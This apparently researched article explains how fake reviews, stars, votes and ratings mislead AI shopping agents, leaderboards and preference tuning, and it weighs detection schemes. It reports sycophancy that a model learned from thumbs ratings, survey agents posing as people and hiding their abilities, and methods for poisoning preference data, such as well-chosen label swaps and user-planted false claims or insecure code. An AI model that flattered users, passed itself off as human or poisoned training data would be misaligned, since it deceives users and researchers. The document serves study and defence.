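# Faked and engagement-driven behavioural data in AI agents, and the schemes meant to verify it

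## How records of human behaviour guide AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts on someone's behalf by searching the web, editing files, filling in forms or buying things. Much of what guides it comes from behavioural records, which are stored traces of what a person or account did, such as a vote, a star rating, a click or an accepted edit. Developers train agents on these records, and agents also look them up while working, as when a shopping agent compares review scores before choosing a kettle.

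Both uses assume that people's behaviour towards a thing is evidence of its worth. This assumption fails if someone fabricated the record, or if the behaviour was real but had a cause other than the thing's worth, such as flattery or habit. A scheme that fixes one of these problems may not fix the other.

### Training on what people did

Preference tuning is training that makes a model more likely to give responses people preferred and less likely to give those they rejected. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes where it fits in the company's training process. OpenAI first fine-tunes a model already trained on a large body of text, using ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then scores the model's answers to prompts with a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals include correctness,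 safety and whether users like the answer.

A model produces far too many answers during training for people to rate them all. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, on past feedback to predict how highly people would rate each new answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how they used people's reactions to train Meta's chatbot. Users can press and hold on a reply to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. The team took a million logged exchanges and labelled each reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so the team over-sampled those replies until they made up a tenth of the data. A model trained on the labels then estimated how likely any new reply was to draw a heart. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to a prompt, and the team used the best-scoring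 one to update the chatbot. Most of the weight in the scoring went to separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which the team built from paid annotators' judgments. In a live test that assigned users at random to different versions, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, or roughly 1.28 per thousand messages instead of one.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts among live users. It was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, as expected of a model that had learned to predict only hearts.

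Some methods don't use a separate reward model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes one that uses the user's next message instead. In one example, a user asks for a bare yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its old reply with and without the complaint in view. Words that the complaint makes less probable count against the reply. A user's actions can affect the model quickly, after about five hours for the code editor Cursor, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

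### Reading records at run time

Millions of Americans now hand purchases to AI agents, according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*. The agent sees a page or data feed that shows prices, star ratings and review counts, and chooses what to buy. The ratings and review counts can affect its choice without any training taking place, because they are part of the text or image the model is processing.

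Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured how much ratings and reviews affect agents' choices. They built a mock online shop with eight products on a page, asked agents to choose for a typical buyer, and randomly varied positions, prices, average ratings, review counts and badges. They estimate that if an agent would pick a product 10% of the time, another 0.1 stars would raise that to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.3% with GPT-4.1. Doubling the number of reviews would let a seller charge 17% to 37% more, depending on the model, without losing market share. Because the researchers varied the numbers at random and kept the products the same, the agents were responding to the numbers themselves.

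Those models date from 2025. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* later tested nine models and found a similar pattern. When every listing on a shelf was honest, the models chose the one with 4.9 stars in 2,277 of 2,915 purchases, or 78%. This was one writer's own experiment, and the exact share presumably depends on which listings the writer included.

Popularity also helps decide which tools an agent gets. A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *Skill-Composer* (2026) reports that one marketplace, SkillsMP, indexed over 4 million skill files as of November 2026, and names popularity ranking as one existing way to retrieve them. A reputation score is a number that summarises past feedback about a seller, tool or agent, and agents or their users rely on it to decide whom to trust. Agents may also consult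 these scores for other agents, and some of the scores are stored on public blockchains.

Before training, a developer can filter or reweight the data, and any single record is one among perhaps a million. A shopping agent, by contrast, reads a listing much as the seller and the marketplace present it, and one false number in it can determine what the agent buys. But the damage from a bad listing can end with that purchase, while behaviour learned in training stays in the model and can affect everyone who uses it afterwards.

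### Who makes the records, and at what cost

Explicit feedback is a judgment that a user states. A thumbs-up takes about a second, but judging by Meta's figures, very few people bother. (Han and colleagues call the heart an implicit signal, but it fits better with the thumbs-up because the user is stating a judgment.) Developers treat explicit feedback as a verdict on the answer, and often as a proxy, a measurable quantity they optimise in place of what they actually want. Meta's team wanted user satisfaction. To justify using hearts, they checked whether people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, and found that a heart ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds. This is some evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction, though continued use is itself only a proxy for it.

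Implicit feedback is a judgment inferred from what a user does. The user creates it without extra effort and may not know it exists. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub told individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, that new terms on their data would take effect on 24 April unless they opted out. The records GitHub may now train on include accepted or modified suggestions and navigation patterns, as well as explicit thumbs ratings.

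Developers treat a kept suggestion as evidence that it was useful, and a complaint as evidence that the reply was bad. This requires an assumption, because algorithms cannot observe a user's satisfaction directly and behaviour is only indirect evidence of it. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for fitting a model to one user's tastes, explicitly assumes that users who correct a model are, on average, trying to get a response they would like better, though any one follow-up might simply move the task along. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two collections of real chat logs for such feedback. Taking account of what users had objected to improved a model on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

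Third-party ratings come from people other than the agent's user. Buyers write reviews, developers star a skill, and each download adds one to a counter. Writing an honest review requires buying the product and spending a few minutes, while adding to a download count requires only a download. Some popularity claims involve no third party. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) tested single sentences that a seller can add to a listing for free, including a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the product. In six of the conditions tested, the product with the added sentence won at least 95% of choices against an otherwise matched product at the same price.

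Agents treat these records as signs of quality, but the evidence for doing so can be weak. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied ClawHub, a registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Of its 65,175 skills in June 2026, 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment. They treat downloads as a measure of attention rather than active use, and caution that a star is not evidence that anyone inspected the skill.

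Human demonstrations are records of people doing a task, which developers use as examples for a model to imitate. Demonstrations take working time, so companies look for ways to collect them from work people are already doing. In spring 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. The aim was to teach agents skills such as navigating dropdown menus. A company memo told staff that they could help just by doing their daily work, according to News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* that by late June Meta was investigating security concerns about the tool and planned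 to pause the programme for an unstated period.

### Fabricated records and misleading ones

A record of behaviour is useful to an agent's user if it tracks what that person would endorse with time to think and some knowledge of how things turned out. Genuine and faked records can each meet or fail this standard.

| | Tracks what the person would endorse on reflection | Does not track it |
|---|---|---|
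| **Genuine record** | A developer keeps a suggested bug fix, and months later is still glad of it. | A user gives a thumbs-up to a reply that flatters a bad plan. |
| **Fabricated record** | The seller of a sound kettle posts fifty invented five-star reviews. People who bought the kettle would agree with them. | A made-up shop offers a $6 scented candle with a perfect 5.0 from 39,000 reviews. |

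The candle comes from the Search Engine Journal test, in which agents bought fakes of this kind 37% of the time. The bug fix and the kettle are invented, but the thumbs-up has a well-known real counterpart. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to please and agree. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings. OpenAI thinks these ratings likely amplified the shift, since user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Nothing in either account suggests that anyone faked a rating.

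Fake reviews do the buyer no harm if the kettle they praise is good. But a seller who posts fifty of them would have posted the same fifty for a kettle that leaked, so they give an AI agent no reason to believe the kettle is good. The same applies to any record that would exist whether or not it was true.

An authenticity check separates genuine records from fabricated ones, but the person who relies on the agent cares whether the records are sound or misleading. The check helps to the extent that fabricated records are mostly misleading and genuine ones mostly sound, which will vary from one kind of record to another.

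### Three questions for a verification scheme

Some records are also hard to classify as genuine or fabricated. If the kettle seller pays a real customer to leave five stars, the customer exists, bought the kettle and typed the review, but the rating is weak evidence that the kettle is good. For any record, it is clearer to ask whether the event happened, whether a distinct person was behind it, and whether it means what people take it to mean.

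Provenance and attestation can help show whether the event happened. Provenance is a record of where data came from and what has been done to it since. An attestation is a signed statement by a device, program or party that something is true. For example, a marketplace could attest that an account bought the kettle before reviewing it. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* recommends digital signatures to make the lineage of data traceable, and several independent input channels that can be checked against each other. A signature lets a reader verify who vouched for a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer can still be wrong or lying. Xiong and Zhang note that signed provenance certifies something narrow, and that a skill can have it without being safe.

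A Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many by controlling many identities, defeats schemes that verify only that an event happened. If a seller opens fifty accounts, buys a kettle from himself with each one and reviews them all, the marketplace can truthfully attest that every purchase took place. An agent that relies on these records would still count fifty satisfied customers where there are none. Someone who can press thumbs-up from many accounts can distort training data in the same way.

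A customer paid to leave a review and a ChatGPT user who enjoyed being flattered can both pass signature and identity checks, because in each case the event happened and one real person was behind it. Neither check shows why they pressed the button or whether they would stand by it later. Conversely, an unsigned complaint about a leaking kettle can be accurate even if it comes from an anonymous account.

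## How behavioural records are faked, and what it costs

Someone who fakes reviews or votes has to produce enough of them to change a decision, and each one costs something. Faking pays when the number of records needed, multiplied by the cost of each, comes to less than the gain:

*n* × *c* < *G*

Suppose the seller of a leaky kettle needs 50 five-star reviews, can buy them for 50 cents each, and expects them to bring in $200 of extra profit. He spends $25 and comes out $175 ahead. If the marketplace removes half of his reviews, he has to buy 100 to keep 50, and his bill doubles to $50. In general, faking reviews is profitable if *n* × *c* / *s* < *G*, where *n* is the number of reviews he needs, *c* is the price of each, *s* is the share that survives removal, and *G* is the extra profit he expects before paying for them.

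The number of fake stars or reviews needed depends on how many competing products have. Xiong and Zhang found that most skills on the ClawHub registry have no stars. A few fake stars would therefore put a skill ahead of most others. Fifty reviews look like very few next to a competitor's 39,000.

The cost of a faked record is the price of the account plus the price of the act, such as a click or a written review. A forger can reuse accounts, so one that costs 26 cents and rates ten different products adds 2.6 cents to the cost of each rating. Posting fifty reviews of one kettle still takes fifty accounts, but the forger can spread their cost by using them to review other sellers' kettles too.

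### The price of an account

Most platforms send a new user a code by text message to confirm that a person with a phone is signing up. Some companies get around this by running farms of thousands of SIM cards and selling the codes they receive. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these codes for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

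The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A code cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. Prices also vary by platform, from a global average of $0.12 for Amazon to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

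That is a lower bound on the cost of fifty usable accounts, because the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index so far covers only the codes, and a code doesn't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Many platforms can block cheap virtual numbers but struggle to tell a forger's physical SIM from an ordinary customer's. If every attempt cost 26 cents, a working account would cost $1.24 at the lower success rate and 29 cents at the higher one, so a forger may save money by paying more for a better number.

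A new account also has no history, which a platform may treat as suspicious. Smaller vendors trade existing accounts, or build up a history on new ones by hand before selling them. Stronger identity checks would raise the price of accounts further, but people may also rent out their verified identities. These include personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a real person who has enrolled only once.

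High prices in one country protect its users only if a foreign account is less useful there. The Cambridge team looked at eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see the country code of an account's phone number. It found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where someone can register an account in one country and use it in another. The same presumably applies to product reviews, so Japan's rules do little for a shopper in Tokyo if the marketplace accepts reviews from accounts registered in Russia.

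### Scripts and paid clicks

Some platforms have no such barrier. Moltbook, a social network that went viral in late January 2026, lets AI agents post, comment, vote and build up a reputation score called karma. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the site's database was open to anyone on the internet. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per person. Moltbook had no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, so one person with a simple script could have added millions. It also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, and people could post as one.

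Running 88 agents isn't necessarily cheating on a site built for agents, and Wiz attributes the missing safeguards to how new such sites are. But 1.5 million was far more than the number of independent participants. Wiz counted registrations, not votes, so its figures don't show how much anyone inflated karma scores, but they do show that the accounts needed to do so cost almost nothing.

Paid human clicks usually cost more than scripted ones, but they are harder to spot because they come from real people with ordinary accounts. On GitHub, a site where developers publish software, users can give a project a star. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to get stars that don't reflect real interest. A project's owner can buy them in batches, swap them with other owners for no money, or offer gifts to anyone who leaves one. GitHub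 forbids all three, and the paper counts all three as fake, even though a genuine user may have given the star in a swap or in return for a gift.

Fake engagement costs more when it takes more effort to produce. According to the University of Cambridge, a 2022 study found that about ten euros bought either 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, so one comment cost as much as 450 views. Language models have since made passable text much cheaper to produce, which has probably narrowed the price gap. Feedback stored on a public blockchain can also incur a network fee for each entry.

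### Fake stars on GitHub

He and colleagues built a detector, StarScout, and ran it on public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which include 326 million stars. They reasoned that a seller who uses each account once leaves behind thousands of accounts that starred one project and then did nothing else. Reusing accounts saves money, but the seller has to deliver each order within a promised time, so the same accounts keep starring the same projects in short bursts. To find this "lockstep" pattern, the team searched for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which every project had received stars from at least half the accounts within a 30-day window.

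Neither pattern proves that any particular star is fake. A real user may open an account, star a friend's project and lose interest in GitHub. Fake accounts also star famous projects, apparently as cover. The team therefore kept only projects that met two conditions. In at least one month, the project had to receive more than 50 suspect stars, and these had to make up over half of its new stars that month. Suspect stars also had to make up more than a tenth of all the stars the project had ever received. This reduced the number of suspected fake stars from about 6 million to 3.81 million, across 18,617 projects and 301,000 accounts.

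Nobody has a list of all the fake stars on GitHub, so the team tested StarScout indirectly. StarScout found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in a known malware campaign. The team also checked how many of the projects and accounts it flagged had since disappeared from GitHub. About 90% of the projects had gone, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. This is good evidence that StarScout finds problematic projects, but weaker evidence about individual accounts. It is also only indirect evidence of fake stars, since GitHub may have removed some projects for breaching copyright.

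Suspected fakes never made up more than about 1% of the stars given in a month, but they were concentrated on a small set of projects. In July 2024, 16.66% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month had a suspected fake-star campaign. An AI agent looking for a tool among these newly popular projects would therefore have had much more than a 1% chance of picking one with a suspected campaign.

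Most of the projects with campaigns were active for less than ten days. Many of the deleted projects were named as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most were malware in disguise. One project had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspect, and its code stole cryptocurrency from people who ran it.

An honest project gains little from fake stars. In He and colleagues' model of how many real stars a project attracts each month, a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with about 0.07% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% for a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, the association with fake stars turned slightly negative. These are correlations, and an owner who buys stars may also neglect the project in other ways. But the pattern fits the cost condition, because a thief who needs a project to look popular for one week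 has no reason to care what happens in the third month.

Only 78 of these projects appeared on GitHub's Trending page in the archive that He and colleagues used, which covered just five programming languages. They take this as a sign that GitHub's ranking method filters out most projects with inflated star counts. An agent that reads the raw star count doesn't benefit from that filtering.

### AI agents posing as people

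Some of the best measurements of AI agents imitating people come from online surveys. A survey answer is a stored human judgment, much like the ratings that paid annotators gave Meta's team, so someone who can fake one can probably fake the other. Many surveys also pay for each response, so a fraudster who wants only the money can profit from even one fake response if it costs less to produce than it earns.

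*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini model. For each survey, the agent received an invented person's age, education, income, state and politics, and it kept a memory of its earlier answers. Westwood tested it with 300 personas on 20 questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless people. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also hid its abilities, declining 97.7% of the time when asked to do tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing FORTRAN code.

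Each survey cost about $0.05 to complete. Against a typical payment of $1.50, that leaves a profit of about $1.45.

Westwood calculated how many fake respondents it would take to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents, and the number of fakes needed ranged from 10 to 52. At five cents each, 52 fake responses would cost $2.60.

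The $2.60 covers only the cost of running the model. The forger would also need accounts with the polling company, which would have to pick those accounts for the sample. Westwood notes this, and thinks polls that recruit by random phone dialling or by postal address are probably immune. To save time, he generated most of the answers without the part of the system that imitates human typing and mouse movements. The 99.8% therefore measures how well the agent answers questions, and is little evidence of whether its behaviour on the page would have exposed it.

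Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Reply to Westwood*. They argue that completing one survey is much easier than lasting as a member of a managed panel, where the company can compare a person's devices, history and behaviour across many surveys. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, a company that runs such a panel, and another used to advise it. Their point about cost is still fair, because an account that has to stay credible for months costs more than one that has to pass a single test.

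Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, put 12 tests for AI into a survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to several AI agents, and to respondents on seven online platforms. They kept the five tests that people tested in person almost never failed but commercial agents often did. The most effective one checked typing for signs such as an unnaturally even rhythm and too few keystrokes. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed any of the five, while every commercial agent working from a simple prompt failed at least one. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, accessed through the company CloudResearch.

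Other evidence is also uneven. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific paid for that study and supplied the detection tool. Surveys outside managed panels can fare much worse. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey shared through professional and social media networks in September 2025. Its organisers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspect that AI wrote most of the responses.

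### Why behaviour alone gets harder to judge

A detector relies on a difference between fake and genuine behaviour. StarScout looks for accounts that act in lockstep, and the survey tests look for odd typing. Once forgers know about a difference, they can pay to remove it. As fakes come to resemble genuine records, a detector can catch the same share of fakes only by flagging more genuine records. If the two became identical in every respect the detector could observe, it would flag the same share of each and could not tell them apart.

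Real people are also becoming harder to tell from AI. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, some of them presumably to get help from a chatbot. When a real person submits a response that a chatbot wrote, it is hard to classify as genuine or fake. Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss this kind of help. When a person assisted one of their commercial agents with the survey, a third of the runs passed, although a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed.

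Even when a detector is good, about half of the records it flags as fake can be genuine. If 500 of 10,000 records are fake, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine records will flag 450 fake records and 475 genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fake | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Genuine | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

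Of the 925 flagged records, 450 are fake, or just under half. The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a fake record as a genuine one, but genuine records outnumber fakes by 19 to 1, so it flags slightly more genuine records than fakes. If better imitation halves the catch rate to 45%, the detector flags 225 fakes and the same 475 genuine records. Fewer than a third of its flags are then correct, and it misses 275 fakes instead of 50.

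How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged record. A developer filtering training data can throw away all 925. This reduces the share of fakes in the remaining data from 5% to about 0.55%, but also removes 475 of the 9,500 good records. That is often worthwhile, unless the lost records come mostly from one group of people. Westwood worries that harder tests in surveys may screen out people with less education or those answering in a second language.

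A platform that closes accounts has less room for error. StarScout's evidence isn't enough to justify punishing anyone, according to He and colleagues. Even if StarScout were right about 99% of the projects it listed, around 180 would be wrongly accused.

Zhang and colleagues flagged 12 of 200 respondents on Prolific and 41 of 100 on Mechanical Turk. If honest people online fail the tests as often as the in-person participants did, about five of the 12 flags on Prolific would be false alarms, compared with two or three of the 41 on Mechanical Turk. A flag from the same tests is therefore much stronger evidence of AI on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific.

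### What detection is good for

Detection can be useful even when individual flags are unreliable, because it makes faking more expensive. Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build agents that could pass as human in their survey. The tests caught all six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey. A seventh designer knew every test and could practise against them, and the tests never caught the final version of that agent. But it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so a fraudster using it would lose over $5 each time. Because knowing the tests helped so much, Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing them.

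Filtering can also repair the data. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Removing the flagged responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

Detection also doesn't require proof of identity. StarScout uses public records, and the survey tests use only what happens on the page, so an honest respondent can stay anonymous. Identity checks raise privacy concerns, especially in surveys on sensitive subjects, and Westwood points out that the person who was checked may not be the one who answers.

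The higher cost deters people who are paid by the record more than those who want to change a poll's result. At $6.23 each, the 52 responses in Westwood's hardest case would cost about $324, plus the cost of the accounts. That is over a hundred times the $2.60 they would cost without such tests, but probably still cheap for anyone with a serious interest in an election.

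## How false feedback changes models and rankings

A forger may need thousands of false votes to shift a ranking of AI models, but a few hundred false examples can sometimes change what a model learns. The number needed depends on the formula that turns feedback into scores and on how much honest feedback there is on the same question.

### From votes to scores

Sites such as LMArena rank language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to give every model a score. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, the probability that a voter prefers A's reply is

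*P*(A beats B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

where exp(*a*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *a*. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero gives each model a 50% chance, and in general *a* − *b* is the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning. The site picks the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of A's votes divided by B's.

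Suppose A leads B by 520 votes to 480. The gap is log(520/480), or +0.08, so A ranks first. Someone then adds 100 false votes for B. The count is now 520 to 580, the gap is −0.11, and B ranks first. Adding 41 false votes would have been enough. A forger who could change recorded votes would need to change only 21, because each change takes a vote from A and gives it to B.

The number of false votes needed to change a ranking grows with the number of honest votes. If A led by 5,200 to 4,800, the same gap of +0.08, B would need 401 extra votes to overtake it.

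Many developers train reward models with the same formula, where the two competitors are replies to one prompt and a reply's score is its reward. A false vote pushes these scores the wrong way, as it would in a ranking, but the effect can also spread to similar replies that nobody voted on.

### Why votes on other models matter

A forger can promote model A by voting only on pairs that don't include it. Suppose a site ranks three models and has 1,000 votes on each pair. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks models by total wins.

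| | Honest votes | After 50 people vote dishonestly |
|---|---:|---:|
| A against B | 480–520 | 480–520 |
| A against C | 600–400 | 600–400 |
| B against C | 600–400 | 550–450 |
| **Total wins for A** | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| **Total wins for B** | 1,120 | 1,070 |
| **Total wins for C** | 800 | 850 |

With honest votes, B ranks first. Then 50 people who prefer B to C vote for C instead. B loses 50 wins and drops below A, even though no vote involving A has changed and B still beats A head to head.

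The Borda count, a voting system in which each voter ranks all the candidates, is known to have this weakness. With three candidates, a first choice gets three points, a second choice two and a third choice one, and the candidate with the most points wins. Supporters of one candidate can hurt a strong rival by ranking it last, below candidates they like less. Earlier research found that the Bradley–Terry formula implicitly ranks by the Borda count, so a ranking of AI models could have the same weakness.

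Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested how far fake votes could raise a model's rank, using a public LMArena dataset of over 100,000 real votes on 55 models. For each model they wanted to promote, they simulated up to 10,000 extra votes on random pairs of models and cast each vote whichever way helped the promoted model most. The largest rise was 20 places. Of the 55 models, 23 could rise by more than ten places and eight could reach the top five.

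That method is slow because it recalculates the scores for every vote. A simpler rule is to vote for the promoted model whenever it appears and for the weaker model whenever it doesn't. This raised models by up to 15 places and put 15 of them in the top five. With either method, a rise of two or three places generally took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total.

Models were easiest to move up the rankings when many rivals had slightly higher scores. LMArena reports scores on the Elo scale, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes against the lower-scoring model. A model with ten rivals no more than 50 points ahead can pass several of them with a small gain.

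Fleisig and colleagues also found a way to raise a model's ranking with votes that each reflect a real preference. Some models do unusually well on certain kinds of request, such as those in a particular language. By adding copies of real votes on Hungarian prompts, the team moved a model called Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. The new ranking would mislead someone choosing a model for work in English, and checking that each vote is genuine wouldn't reveal the problem.

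The team ran these experiments on stored data and, for ethical reasons, didn't try to move models up or down the rankings on a live site. Their main results also assume that the forger can tell which models wrote the replies, which LMArena tries to hide. When they tested this assumption, they guessed correctly more than 80% of the time for most of the openly available models they tried, but only 40% to 50% of the time for OpenAI models they could access only through the company's servers. Random guesses would have been right 25% of the time.

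Rankings based on more votes are harder to move. When the team varied the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, changing the same percentage of votes produced about the same rise. LMArena's main text ranking has over 5 million votes, about 50 times as many as the dataset, so a rise that took 2,000 votes in the simulation might take 100,000 there. Some of its specialist rankings, such as those for code and search, have vote counts closer to the dataset's.

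### How ratings change a model

Preference tuning uses the same kind of feedback as rankings, but to change how a model behaves. Two common methods do this without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of replies, and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single replies marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Both methods keep a copy of the model from before the tuning, called the reference model. For any reply, they calculate how much more likely the reply has become:

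*r* = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the reference model)

At the start the two models are identical, so *r* is zero for every reply. If training doubles a reply's probability, *r* rises to 0.69.

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For a pair in which someone chose one reply and rejected the other, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>))

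Here β is a constant that the developer sets, and σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*)) turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with β*r* as each reply's score. The loss is small when the formula gives the recorded choice a high probability, so training makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

For a single rated reply, the KTO loss is

1 − σ(*f*β(*r* − *z*))

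where *f* is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and *z* measures how far the model's replies to that prompt have shifted overall since tuning began. After a thumbs-up, the loss falls as the reply becomes more likely. After a thumbs-down, it falls as the reply becomes less likely.

Neither formula accounts for whether the reply is true or who rated it. A developer can filter the ratings first, but any false rating that gets through counts as much as an honest one.

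### Which false labels do the most damage

Each training step slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss. If a forger swaps the labels on a pair, so that the rejected reply counts as the chosen one, the pair pushes the parameters in the opposite direction to the one the correct labels would.

For DPO, let *m* stand for β(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>). An honest label pushes *m* up with strength σ(−*m*) and a swapped label pushes it down with strength σ(*m*), so swapping a label changes the push by σ(−*m*) + σ(*m*), which always equals 1. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) applies this to a simplified type of model in which the direction of the push is also fixed. Swapping a given label then changes the push in the same way at any point in training, and the effects of separate swaps add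 together. Swaps that push in the same direction therefore reinforce each other, while those that push in scattered directions largely cancel out.

Real language models are more complicated, but an experiment on reward models found a similar pattern. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two small reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs of replies labelled mainly for safety. They then swapped some of the labels, retrained the models and tested how well the models recognised the safer of two replies.

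| Labels swapped | Safety score, 1B model | Safety score, 3B model |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 5%, chosen at random | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| 0.5%, chosen for effect | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| 5%, chosen for effect | 71.8 | 75.1 |

Swapping about 5,100 labels at random barely changed the safety scores, but swapping around 500 well-chosen ones lowered the scores by eight or nine points. The team chose them by finding safety-related patterns of activity inside a trained reward model and picking the pairs whose two replies differed most on those patterns. The swapped labels therefore all pushed training in much the same wrong direction, and each swap also removed one of the clearest genuine examples.

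These chosen swaps did not lower the models' scores on general chat by more than two points, so a developer who checked only general quality might not notice the problem. But to choose the labels this way, the forger would need access to the training data and a reward model, which a member of the public using a thumbs-up button does not have.

An experiment may swap more labels than necessary, even if they were carefully chosen. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method that takes a set of swapped labels and looks for a smaller set that would produce the same reward model.

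### False ratings from an ordinary user

Poisoning means inserting false records into training data to change what a model learns. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether an ordinary user, who can't write the model's answers, could do this with only prompts and ratings.

The attacker gets the model to make a false claim in some of its replies, then gives those replies a thumbs-up. The claim must appear only some of the time, because the attacker can't reward a claim the model never makes, and training could hardly make a claim more likely if the model always made it. Once the developer trains on the ratings, the model may repeat the claim to people who ask an ordinary question about the subject.

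The team tested this on two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, and reported the main results for one, Zephyr-7B. In the standard set-up, they poisoned 200 of 2,000 training examples and took the rest from a public dataset of general feedback. One test used the false claim that an invented animal called a wag lives in the African jungle. Another used fake financial news, such as a sudden 9% fall in the S&P 500, a US share index. A third encouraged the model to write code that skips a standard security check.

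The team mostly used KTO, and measured the results both with questions that offered two possible answers and with open questions.

| What the attack promoted | Type of question | Poisoned examples | False or insecure answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Invented animal | Two options | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65%, up from 5% |
| Invented animal, trained with DPO | Two options | 200 of 2,000 | 11% |
| Invented animal, trained with DPO | Open | 200 of 2,000 | 5% |
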